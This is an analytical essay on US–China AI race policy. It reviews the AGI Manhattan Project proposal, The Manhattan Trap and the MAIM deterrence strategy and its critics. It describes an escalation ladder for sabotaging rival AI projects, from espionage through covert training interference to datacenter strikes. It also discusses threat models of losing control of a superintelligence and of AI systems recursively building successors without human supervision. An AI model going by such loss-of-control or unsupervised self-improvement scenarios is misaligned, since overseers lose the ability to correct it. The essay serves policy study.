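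The tree is more useful as a list of dangers than as a comparison of policies. It has no counterpart showing what could happen if the United States doesn't start a project, although China could still pull ahead or lose control of its AI. "Escalation" covers both an angry statement from Beijing and an exchange of military strikes. The tree also has no branch in which a winning United States offers China a settlement, as Aschenbrenner proposes. That offer might well fail, but leaving it out makes the project look worse than its supporters would accept.

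### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) had reached a similar conclusion three months earlier in *The Manhattan Trap*. Corin Katzke worked at Convergence Analysis, an AI research organization, and Gideon Futerman at the University of Oxford. They name Aschenbrenner and the commission among those calling for a race. They accept two of the racing argument's premises: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival. They try to show that racing is a mistake even if both are true.

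The advantage can be decisive only if AI improves very fast near the level of superintelligence and can defeat nuclear retaliation. If AI improved gradually, other countries would keep up or have time to interfere. But a rational nuclear power that sees a rival approaching such an advantage has a strong reason to attack first. It might choose a limited attack, with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, and hope the war stays limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

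They see three ways for the United States to avoid this danger, but argue that each has a problem. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The project might stay secret, but its electricity use, supply chains and researchers would reveal it. Or China might expect to win and so see no need to attack, but it would expect that only if the race were very close, which would leave the Americans no time to spare for safety.

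Their answer to the first possibility is too quick. The United States might want a head start if China had not yet understood the stakes but soon would. Aschenbrenner expected roughly this. A head start would still be dangerous later, because China might realize it was far behind and attack.

Spying makes the problem worse, because the security needed to protect an American lead may also increase the danger of war. If Chinese spies can steal the project's results, the lead will not last. But security good enough to stop them also takes away China's peaceful way of catching up, which makes force more attractive. Theft would reassure Beijing only if it were quick and nearly complete, and even then China might fear the next model.

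Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence, but they argue that the danger is greater if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage. A system able to defeat every army could also defeat the country that built it, and the rapid improvement needed for such an advantage leaves researchers little time to adapt their safety methods. The few Americans who controlled the system would have a similar advantage over their fellow citizens. This would make a coup far more likely to succeed, so a government that raced to protect democracy might destroy it at home.

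### Would two rational governments hold back?

Many supporters of racing think the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Katzke and Futerman say the danger of racing makes it a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race.

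In their numerical example, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table would give the 2 to the country that holds back, which contradicts their description of the game.) Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one ninth, so a government would need to be only about 11 percent confident that its rival will hold back. This is why the authors believe even imperfect inspections could support a treaty.

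This result depends heavily on the numbers. In the example, a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0, only slightly worse than the 1 it gets when both race. But the case for racing rests on the assumption that coming second could mean permanent subjection. If coming second is worth −50 and the other numbers don't change, a government should hold back only if it is at least about 86 percent confident that its rival will too. And if a government values winning alone at more than 10, it should race whatever its rival does, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

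The paper gives another example of how a government could knowingly take a terrible risk. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they do not. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, they will go ahead and build it. An agreement that brought the 20 percent below 10 would reverse their choice. So on this version of the argument, governments would need a treaty that changes what they expect of each other, and a warning about the dangers of racing would not be enough.

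*The Manhattan Trap* weakens Aschenbrenner's position more than the commission's, because he states the premise of decisive advantage outright. The commissioners wrote more loosely that leadership in key technologies would "tip the balance of power". They could say that AGI is valuable but not decisive, which would give China less reason to attack. But that would make it harder to justify a crash program for AGI with priority over other military orders. *The Manhattan Trap* does not object to the United States trying to keep a general lead in technology.

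Later writers have developed both halves of the argument. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, use a mathematical model to argue that countries could come to favor a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in fighting.

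### What a central project could do better

The best reply to these critics is that the race would continue without a government project, because private companies were already trying to build superintelligence. If China has reason to fear an American government project, it also has reason to fear an American company with the same goal, especially one the government could take over. The choice is then between one publicly controlled project and several under commercial pressure.

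A single project could keep its most important secrets among fewer people, and nobody would have to persuade competing companies to pause together. Foreign governments might also find it easier to negotiate over, because they would have one set of leaders to deal with and fewer facilities to inspect.

The security argument is the stronger half of this case, but security does not require centralization. *America's Superintelligence Project* draws on consultations with former government hackers, datacenter executives and experts on export controls. It reports that American datacenters rely on Chinese factories for key components, many of which an adversary could compromise, and concludes that the country must fix such weaknesses whether or not it starts a national project. If the government can set and enforce strict security rules for private companies, it can gain much of the security benefit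 without concentrating the work. Concentration also carries risks, because a single site gives an attacker a single target, and the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union despite its secrecy.

Central control makes a pause easier only if the people in control want one, because an authority that can stop everyone at once can also keep everyone going. When President Trump rejected the AI executives' call for a slowdown, the companies could still slow down by themselves. If he had controlled a national project, its researchers would have needed his permission.

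### What became of the proposal

Congress had not created an AGI Manhattan Project by December 2026. The closest thing to one in name was the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers with government scientific data, train AI models on that data, and build AI agents to help automate research.

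The mission is meant to use AI to speed up work in fields such as energy, materials and biotechnology. The order does not make AGI the goal, put the leading companies under government direction, or provide funding on the scale Aschenbrenner imagined. Some of the mission's tools could also help AI research, and a suspicious foreign government might not be reassured by its stated purpose. But American companies continued to build the most advanced general models themselves.

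The commission shifted its focus in its 2025 report. According to a summary by the research group Beyond the Horizon, the report called for a single agency to run sanctions and export controls, selective separation of American and Chinese supply chains, and subsidies for domestic production in industries important to national security. These measures would hinder China and protect American industry, but they would not organize a national effort to build AGI.

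In 2026 the government also sought access to leading AI models before their release. This brought officials closer to the most advanced systems than the Genesis Mission did, but their role was to examine what companies had already built. The companies still chose their own research goals and paid for their own datacenters. Pre-release access is a form of oversight that a country could adopt without wanting to race.

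By then the largest technology companies were spending so much on datacenters that they hardly needed the funding the commission had proposed. The United States therefore got much of the rapid construction the commission wanted without the public declaration that worried its critics. Chinese leaders could still see the datacenters, even though no American law had announced a race to AGI.

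## How deterrence by sabotage is meant to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the fact that a country can't hide its largest datacenters and would struggle to defend them. If a government tried to build superintelligence first, its rivals could see the project and would have strong reasons to stop it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which each state expects another to disable its project if it bids for dominance in AI. They think this expectation could keep the peace, much as fear of retaliation has between nuclear powers.

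### Why a state would hold back

Hendrycks and colleagues argued against the Manhattan Project proposal that rivals have a reason to intervene whether the builder keeps control of superintelligence or loses it. A promise of good behavior might ease the fear of domination, although Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that Russia would be reassured by one from Washington. But no promise would protect other countries if the builder lost control by accident. Hendrycks and Khoja, who both work at the Center for AI Safety, expect even the builder's allies to be alarmed if it let AI systems design their successors with little human supervision. Aschenbrenner's offer of noninterference and shared benefits would therefore address the fear of domination but not the fear of an accident.

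It is uncertain whether superintelligence would let its owner dominate a nuclear power. Hendrycks (2025) concedes in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence) that defeating nuclear deterrence is "a high bar". According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect submarines and missiles, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. But the argument for MAIM requires only that governments fear domination. Leaders who saw a one in five chance of losing their deterrent would be unlikely to wait until they were sure.

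A threatened state must also be able to find a rival's project and judge how close it is to superintelligence. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks called the United States "basically an open book" to China on AI. Satellites can find a giant datacenter, but it is harder to know what the AI inside can do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that tests of its abilities are often wrong.

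A state must then be able to disable the project, and Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states can. Frontier AI requires billions of dollars of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A builder could fix some of these weaknesses, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect that doing so would take so much time and effort that the builder would fall behind its competitors.

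Sabotaging an AI project is much easier than matching it, so countries with weak AI industries could take part in MAIM too. Russia has little chance of building superintelligence first, but it has spies, hackers and missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country in this position might start a preventive war if it decided it could neither disrupt the leading projects nor steal their best models.

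Finally, the state building superintelligence has to expect this sabotage. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, defines deterrence as making an action less attractive by attaching a penalty to it. The penalty can influence a government only if the government believes in it beforehand. A state convinced that rivals will disable its project has little reason to spend a fortune on it, while a state that doesn't see the danger will go ahead. Its rivals may still stop it, but they will have to fight to do so because deterrence has failed.

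Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) conclude in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM works only if the main governments already believe in it. Each government has to think that the others see frontier AI beyond some point as either extremely dangerous or a route to world domination. The paper compares the risk that this belief isn't shared to a familiar problem in nuclear security, that there is always someone who doesn't get the word.

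### The escalation ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* ranks the ways to interfere with a rival's project from mildest to most violent, a sequence strategists call an escalation ladder. The paper calls the attacks on this ladder "maiming attacks".

Espionage is the lowest rung. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology, so this requires no new policy, and governments can use what they learn to decide whether they need to do more. The next rung is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers interfere with an AI system's training so that it fails or turns out worse than its developers hoped. The paper's precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges while their operators looked for ordinary faults.

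The next rung up is overt cyberattacks, which disrupt a datacenter or its power supply and make it clear to the owner that someone has attacked. If those fail, a government might consider a physical strike on the datacenter. The paper calls such strikes "likely unnecessary", and Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that they would be "pretty needless" if states had developed good enough cyberattacks. On the top rung, a state threatens things unconnected with AI, and the dispute becomes a general conflict between nuclear powers.

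The ladder also lets rivals communicate with a government that is determined to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja would have the rivals take gradually stronger measures, each showing that they are more worried than before and willing to go further. MAIM could slow a project that it failed to deter, because the builder would have to spend money and time on protection instead of research. If the builder hardened its project and refused both negotiations and inspections, its rivals could be confident of its intentions before they considered anything drastic.

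Covert sabotage is a poor way for a government to show its resolve, since the targeted company may mistake it for a software fault. An overt attack shows resolve much more clearly, but it is also more dangerous because it puts pressure on the victim's leaders to respond. A government would therefore do better to talk before escalating.

Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to treat an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems engineer the next generation of AI by themselves, as a red line that would bring sabotage if crossed. They write that disruption would "clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were doing this, but research in which AI only assists people would not cross the line. They chose this activity because it is the most likely way for a country with a lead of months to jump to superintelligence, and also a likely way to lose control of AI.

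They think some red lines can work without being exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. But they agree that a threat to sabotage "AGI" would be too vague to guide anyone, and they expect governments to clarify their limits through continuing talks. By contrast, Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, puts a clear red line first among the things that make nuclear deterrence work.

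### Forecast and recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as the situation states are already in or soon will be, and it also recommends that states maintain it. These are separate claims, and an argument for one does not establish the other.

Accounts of how close the world is to MAIM vary. According to the paper's summary, states are "already approaching" a dynamic like nuclear deterrence. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay for TIME, Hendrycks and Schmidt expected MAIM to "become the default regime" as nations recognized the possibility. Two weeks after the paper came out, Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing a situation the world might reach later, and that he did not think China was considering such ideas. By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja were calling the default "unstructured preemption", in which frightened governments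 sabotage one another without agreed signals or limits. They described MAIM as a more orderly arrangement that governments could develop from those impulses.

The later version is easier to defend because it requires evidence only that China or Russia would be tempted to interfere once they took superintelligence seriously, not that either has adopted a policy of deterring it. It also gives states a reason to act, since they would get the orderly arrangement only by working for it.

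A commenter on an AI safety research forum objected that *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* presented what its authors wanted as "inevitable to happen", and that they seemed to be trying too hard to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. The commenter had noticed the same habit in Aschenbrenner's essays. Under MAIM, though, a self-fulfilling prophecy has some merit, because if enough officials expect sabotage, they have a reason to avoid provoking it. Hendrycks admitted that "socializing" the idea in Washington was the main task. But forecasting sabotage can also lead officials to prepare for it and make their rivals feel less secure.

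The authors deny advocating attacks and say they are explaining what states would do to protect themselves. The paper describes strikes on datacenters as something "some leaders may contemplate". Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotage to self-defense, arguing that the state seeking total dominance through superintelligence has created the danger.

The denial is fair if it means that nobody should bomb or hack a datacenter now. But the TIME essay recommends that the United States expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks and make clear that any destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation". The CAIS Action Fund, the political arm of Hendrycks's organization, called the paper "a call to action" and "not a theoretical exercise" in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*. Deterrence requires governments to prepare for attacks and let rivals know it,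 because rivals won't fear an attack that a government has ruled out.

### Keeping the standoff stable

The first recommendation is that rivals understand the escalation ladder in the same way. Suppose American operators detect an intrusion at a power station that supplies a datacenter. It could be an attempt to delay one AI project or the start of a war. If both governments have already discussed how they would respond to a recursion, the Americans are more likely to recognize a limited act and respond proportionately. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to improve their cyberattacks, so that a frightened government can stop a project without resorting to missiles.

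The strategy calls for companies to build large datacenters far from cities. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the nuclear powers came to aim their weapons at each other's military bases and avoid cities during the Cold War. He wants something similar for AI, so that it doesn't become "mutually assured human destruction". A remote datacenter with its own power plant gives the attacker a target that fewer people depend on. If the plant also served a city, disabling it would cut power to hospitals and homes, and the victim's public would demand revenge.

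Governments also have to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. The same kinds of chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, and a nervous government that couldn't tell which was happening might attack datacenters doing either. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states use the threat of sabotage to demand openness from one another. A country that lets others check what a datacenter is doing gives them less reason to disable it. The proposal follows the example of the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly unarmed surveillance planes over their territory.

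An inspector who learns enough to judge an AI project may also learn how to copy it, so Hendrycks suggests that AI systems do the inspecting. Such a system could read the code on site and report only whether the project complies. The governments on both sides would have to trust the system, and Hendrycks says researchers still need to develop the technology.

Joint off-switches would go further, by letting more than one government shut down a project. A state that caught a rival breaking an agreement could then stop the forbidden work directly, instead of having to choose between protesting and launching an attack that might fail or spread. States would still need to agree on when anyone may use the switch, because otherwise a government could turn off a rival's commercial services in an unrelated dispute.

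Hendrycks and Khoja also advise states not to protect AI projects so heavily that the protection looks like a drastic escalation. Rivals have to assume the worst about a project they can't see or reach. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses was based on the same logic.

These measures differ in how much cooperation they need. A country can spy, prepare cyberattacks and place its datacenters in the desert on its own. It must talk with rivals to reach a shared understanding of the escalation ladder, and it needs their formal consent for inspections and off-switches. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the minimal forms of MAIM require no new treaties, while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. So the version that states could have soonest is also the most vulnerable to mistakes.

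### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks says he chose the name largely to allude to MAD, and that the history of nuclear weapons won't simply repeat itself. Deterrence by sabotage has less in common with MAD than the names suggest.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat should prevent | The use of nuclear weapons | The building of superintelligence in a bid for dominance |
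| When the threatened state acts | After an attack | Before the rival succeeds |
| What the offender loses | Its cities and much of its population | Its AI project, and more if the conflict grows |
| What must remain vulnerable | Cities | AI projects |
| What must survive | Enough weapons to retaliate | Rivals' ability to see and disable the project |
| Whether the offender must know who acted | Yes | No, according to Hendrycks and Khoja |
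| How long it should last | Indefinitely | Some years |

Unlike MAD, which allows a country to own thousands of warheads as long as it doesn't launch them, MAIM treats coming close to having the dangerous technology as grounds for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program before it produced a weapon.

Timing is harder for sabotage than for nuclear retaliation. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and a country with weapons safely at sea can wait until it is sure who attacked. A country watching a rival's AI project has to judge what the project is about to achieve. If it acts too early, it attacks a project that posed no great danger, but by the time it has proof, the rival may already have AI that can defeat the sabotage.

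*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a mathematical version of the comparison. Suppose a nuclear power is considering a surprise attack. Let π be the probability that the attack destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *V* the value of winning, *D* the damage from retaliation, and *I* the cost of attacking. The attack is worthwhile on average only if

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* > 0,

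so *V* must exceed (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π. With a cost of 1, damage of 100 and a 10 percent chance of success, the prize would have to be worth more than 910. More destructive weapons or a more reliable second strike would raise this figure.

In the same paper's model of a race to AGI, the severity of a catastrophe, *D*, does not affect a country's decision whether to race. Waiting makes the country no safer, because its rival may go ahead and cause the catastrophe anyway.

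MAIM would give the waiting country a way to stop its rival, so holding back would be safer than racing, provided that sabotage worked. But sabotage that stops nine projects in ten would deter much less than nuclear retaliation that follows nine attacks in ten. If a project costs 1 and has a 10 percent chance of surviving sabotage, a government that risks losing only the project should start it whenever success would be worth more than 10. The comparable nuclear figure was 910, because a failed surprise attack also brings 100 units of damage. The upper rungs of the ladder make up some of the difference, since a builder that ignores the lower ones also risks a wider war.

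Hendrycks and Khoja object to judging MAIM by the standards of MAD. They argue that a state doesn't need a secure second strike under MAIM because it doesn't retaliate, and that a builder can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. They add that MAD has worked even though governments have often strained its assumptions. These replies are reasonable, but they weaken the argument from nuclear history. The TIME essay credits MAD with preventing catastrophic conflict for decades and predicts a parallel for AI. If MAIM works differently, the Cold War offers much less evidence that it would be stable.

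### How much competition would remain

Deterrence is one of the strategy's three parts. The others are nonproliferation, which keeps dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states, and competitiveness, which covers a country's economic and military strength. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum classify MAIM as the opposite of racing because each side slows the other down. That classification fits superintelligence, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the United States to keep competing hard in nearly everything else.

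Nonproliferation is necessary because nobody can reliably deter a group that doesn't care whether it survives. Governments would record where the best AI chips are, much as they track uranium, and stop smugglers from selling them. Companies would guard model weights and build in safeguards against misuse. According to Hendrycks, the United States wants Russia to know where Russia's fissile material is, and great powers have the same interest in knowing where one another's chips are. He also gives security against terrorists priority over the far more expensive security needed to keep out a superpower. This fits with MAIM, under which superpowers should still be able to see into one another's AI projects.

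AI chips differ from nuclear weapons in that ordinary businesses need them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want to control who receives the chips while letting most of the market continue. Denying chips to a powerful state such as China is a separate policy, which Hendrycks says is worth considering but is not the paper's focus.

The competitive part includes AI-enabled weapons, careful use of AI in military command, domestic chip factories and laws for AI agents. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks said countries could also compete in robotics and drones. He was most worried about Taiwan. More than 90 percent of the value added in the AI chip supply chain comes from Western-allied countries, but the chain ends in Taiwan. He cited forecasters who saw at least a 20 percent chance that China would invade the island within the decade. An invasion would deprive the United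 States of its main advantage. He added that China was spending roughly $50 billion a year on its own chip industry, about as much as the entire CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidized American factories.

The line between permitted competition and a forbidden bid for dominance would be hard to draw. More chips strengthen a country's economy, but they also let it run more AI researchers if it later starts a recursion. A country that equips its army with AI drones looks more threatening to its neighbors, whatever it has promised about superintelligence. The proposal draws the line by purpose and method. A country may build chips and useful AI systems, but it may not have those systems design their successors without human supervision. Rivals would have to check for this inside the datacenter, because both uses look the same from outside.

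Hendrycks and colleagues also reject a hands-off policy, under which the government would require no safety tests, let companies sell chips to anyone and encourage AI developers to release their best models openly. Supporters of this policy think that regulation would help China win and that widely available AI would strengthen defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that defenders would gain more. An engineered virus could spread before anyone had a vaccine, and operators of power grids and water systems are slow to repair weaknesses in old equipment. A terrorist needs to succeed only once, so strengthening both sides could still leave defenders less safe.

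Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect companies to restrain themselves. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that competition largely determines what AI companies do, and that they spend 90 percent or more of their effort on raising money for more computing power. The executives who called for a slowdown in September 2026 were more willing to hold back than he suggested, although they wanted the whole industry to slow down together. Hendrycks thought testing a model for malicious uses took about a week, so a government could require it without giving up much of its lead. A government that required nothing of its companies would also know less in an emergency. He imagined officials in the White House Situation Room learning of a big new Chinese project and having no idea how far their own companies had got. He and his co-authors think a voluntary moratorium would work little better, because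 nobody could detect or stop a country that broke it.

### How the standoff would end

Hendrycks and Khoja see mutual threats against datacenters as a temporary measure. They hope MAIM will hold off superintelligence for some years while governments develop better ways to verify what others are doing. They think deterrence could lead to cooperation because it gives wary governments something to bargain over. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to accept inspectors, who can reassure a rival that would otherwise feel it had to attack. With both inspection and a credible way to stop violations, countries could agree on stricter limits than a recursion ban alone.

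Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think deterrence could buy time to solve technical and social problems, and that cooperation could help people use that time better. But they expect the delay to be temporary. As chips and algorithms improve, developers will be able to reach the same level of AI with smaller datacenters, and eventually rivals will no longer be able to find and disable them easily. States would have to turn the standoff into an agreement before then.

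If people eventually choose to attempt an intelligence recursion, the paper recommends doing so "in a controlled environment with extensive preparation and oversight" rather than "under extreme competitive pressure". Several countries would supervise it together, keep it slow enough for people to follow, and share the benefits. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that states might accept such a project if it came with clear benefit sharing or was "more multilateral", but he said it would come much later. Sharing the benefits would give every participant a reason to let the project continue, and the slower pace would give researchers a chance to notice a failure and stop before the next generation of AI is built.

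Aschenbrenner also hopes the benefits will be shared, but in his plan the United States offers to share them once it is clearly about to win, when other countries have little power to refuse. Under MAIM, countries would agree on the terms while each could still disable the project. Every participant could therefore enforce the bargain but also veto it, so a single frightened government could delay new medicines and the other benefits of superintelligence for years.

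## Whether the threat of sabotage would hold rivals back

Specialists in deterrence replied to MAIM almost at once. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND criticized it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published the same month. In April, David Abecassis of MIRI checked it against seven conditions for deterrence to work. It must be impossible to take the forbidden action without crossing a line, and the threatening state must be able to monitor that line and explain it. That state must also be able and willing to carry out its threat. The offender must care about costs and benefits, and the penalty must outweigh what it hopes to gain. Abecassis thought MAIM framed the problem correctly but fell short on most of these conditions.

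In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja answered several critics by name. They respond best to the objection that deterrence needs exact red lines. They accept much of the criticism about poor visibility and false alarms, but blame the race to superintelligence for both problems. They say least about why a government would risk nuclear war to stop a datacenter.

### Seeing a rival's progress

*An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that superintelligence will probably have no equivalent of the paper filters that helped reveal the first Soviet atomic bomb. American and British weather planes used the filters to catch radioactive dust after the secret test in 1949. Some senior officials in Washington still doubted that the American monopoly was over, and their colleagues had to show them more evidence. With superintelligence, even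 the people who built the system might take a while to agree on what they had.

Jason Ross Arnold develops the objection furthest, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and datacenters, but they might miss an advance that came from better algorithms, a new model architecture or a way of learning from less data. His example is R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost far less than the leading American models and needed much less infrastructure, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. R1 is good evidence that a foreign laboratory can approach the frontier without much warning, but weaker evidence that one could leap far beyond it unnoticed, because DeepSeek was catching up with methods that others had already shown to work.

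Arnold also points out that China would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories that were developing frontier models, some at several sites. The United States would have more difficulty watching China, because Chinese companies have close ties to their government, which can watch its own citizens with few legal limits. Anyone can examine the models China publishes openly, which partly offsets this disadvantage. If both countries adopted MAIM, the United States would probably still have worse information than China on which to base its threats.

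Even a rival that spies on a project can't be sure what its AI will be able to do. Abecassis notes that developers themselves can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. A model's abilities can also grow considerably after its main training, as engineers refine it and build tools around it, so stolen test results might be out of date within a month. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, adds that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. They could have accurate reports of an American project and still fail to see it as a threat.

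Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI's Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't convincingly threaten to sabotage a rival for crossing a line unless it can tell when the rival has crossed it, and it needs the inspections to do that. The state could instead threaten targets it can see, such as ordinary datacenters or sites unrelated to AI, but that would look like blackmail, and the rival would have good reason to resist.

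Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden advances raise the odds of conflict. But they argue that a hidden project would frighten rivals under any policy, and that MAIM at least gives governments a reason to let one another see their projects. Ordinary espionage can also provide some initial visibility, since most laboratories have lax security. One reader defended MAIM in a comment on the article by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney. The reader granted that limited visibility makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence, but thought this mattered little as long as security was terrible and there were few frontier datacenters.

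This fairly answers the charge of circularity, because spies can supply enough information to justify the first demands. But it makes MAIM's stability depend on laboratories staying easy to penetrate, and spies who can monitor a project can often steal from it too. Arnold warns that each government would struggle to tell whether the other's agents were checking on its progress or trying to overtake it. Each would also have a reason to spread false reports understating its own progress to avoid sabotage.

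### Where to draw the line

Strategists use the term "salami slicing" for an aggressor's habit of advancing in steps too small to justify a war. Abecassis gives examples from Ukraine and Taiwan. An AI company could do the same without meaning to. Its models might do a third of its researchers' work one year and half the next, and a rival would have no obvious moment to object. Wildeford and Delaney contrast this with a nuclear launch, which is an unmistakable break from what came before.

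Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an intelligence recursion. Abecassis calls this "as late in the game as one could possibly react". A system that writes software by itself would be allowed, yet the same system might be able to do AI research, and that research might soon produce a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Spies would have to notice that the system had switched to AI research, and their government would have to act, before the weapon was ready.

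Abecassis worries that a recursion could be over before anyone identified it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time. Nobody has observed a recursion, so both views rest on forecasts. Overestimating the time is the more harmful mistake, because a government that expects a year and gets three weeks has lost its chance to act. Cautious officials would therefore plan for something close to the shorter estimate.

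An earlier line, such as a ban on models that could start a recursion, would give more warning but would also cover many products that companies want to sell. AI improves across many skills at once, and a model that programs better will usually be better at AI research too. Abecassis would draw the line even earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or the assembly of enough chips in one place to train a frontier model. Foreign governments could monitor those more easily, but everyone would have to wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI.

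Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a recursion may prove too close to superintelligence to serve as the line countries must not cross, and say that inspections could then support earlier lines. This is a large concession, because *Superintelligence Strategy* lets countries compete freely in chips and commercial AI by forbidding only the last step. If the line had to move back to chips, MAIM would restrict much of the competition it was meant to allow.

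They have a stronger reply to the claim that a line must be exact. Courts enforce laws that require people to act "reasonably", and people can obey these laws even though the word is vague. Delaney offers a military example. Russian pilots don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but they would probably be bolder if they knew that nobody ever would.

In these examples, people can recognize a flagrant case. A judge knows that driving past a school at twice the speed limit is unreasonable, and a radar operator can see a jet over the capital. A thousand AI agents doing research without supervision would be just as flagrant, but a foreign government might not know about them. So Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a threat can work without a precise threshold, but the difficulty is still how much a rival can see.

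In 2026, Amodei reported that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors. People still directed the work, so it was not yet a recursion as Hendrycks and Khoja define it. But the industry had moved much closer to one, and no single release or training run was clearly the point at which a rival should have intervened.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks no such point will come. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields. Somebody would still have to test the discoveries and manufacture the resulting weapons. If he is right, MAIM has no clear trigger, but it also has less to prevent, because neither country would suddenly gain the power to disarm the other. The reader who defended the paper made the related point that the danger to a state comes from the gap between its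 AI and its rival's, whatever level either has reached. The case for MAIM is therefore strongest if progress is slow enough to watch but fast enough for a lead of a few months to grow into dominance.

### How much delay sabotage could buy

Deterrence theorists distinguish threats of denial from threats of punishment. Denial convinces an offender that the attempt will fail, as when a country arms an ally so that an invasion would go badly. Punishment makes the offender worse off even if the attempt succeeds, as sanctions might. Sabotaging an AI project is a form of denial. Abecassis reports that theorists often regard denial as more stable than punishment, but it has to make failure almost certain, and he doubts that sabotage could.

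MIRI's Abecassis points out that even Stuxnet, a cyberweapon built to destroy hardware, probably damaged only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. If a similar attack destroyed 11 percent of the chips in a datacenter, a training run planned for 90 days would take about 101. AI companies would also be a harder target, since they use different kinds of hardware in many buildings, and operators who noticed the damage could cut the power before it spread. The victim of an attack on the training itself would lose some progress, but developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a copy saved before the attack.

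Bombing also has limits. Mazarr repeats the judgment he reached with Rehman and Mueller that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja picture a recursion that runs in a few enormous datacenters and relies on a fragile supply of chips. In that case, the saboteur wouldn't need to destroy a whole industry. Whether a few strikes would be enough depends on how quickly the victim could recover, which Wildeford and Delaney think it might do by using other sites or rebuilding.

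In two war games about the race to superintelligence, players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides kept making progress, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which hacking or even missile strikes stopped AI development, though he admits that the sample is small. The results also depend on what the games' designers and players believe about sabotage, so they are better evidence of what informed people expect than of what would happen.

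RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result by modeling the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both sabotage. The incentives to compete grow stronger when the model includes decisive weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first. In many games, repetition makes cooperation easier because players can punish betrayal later, so its failure to help here is a bad sign for MAIM.

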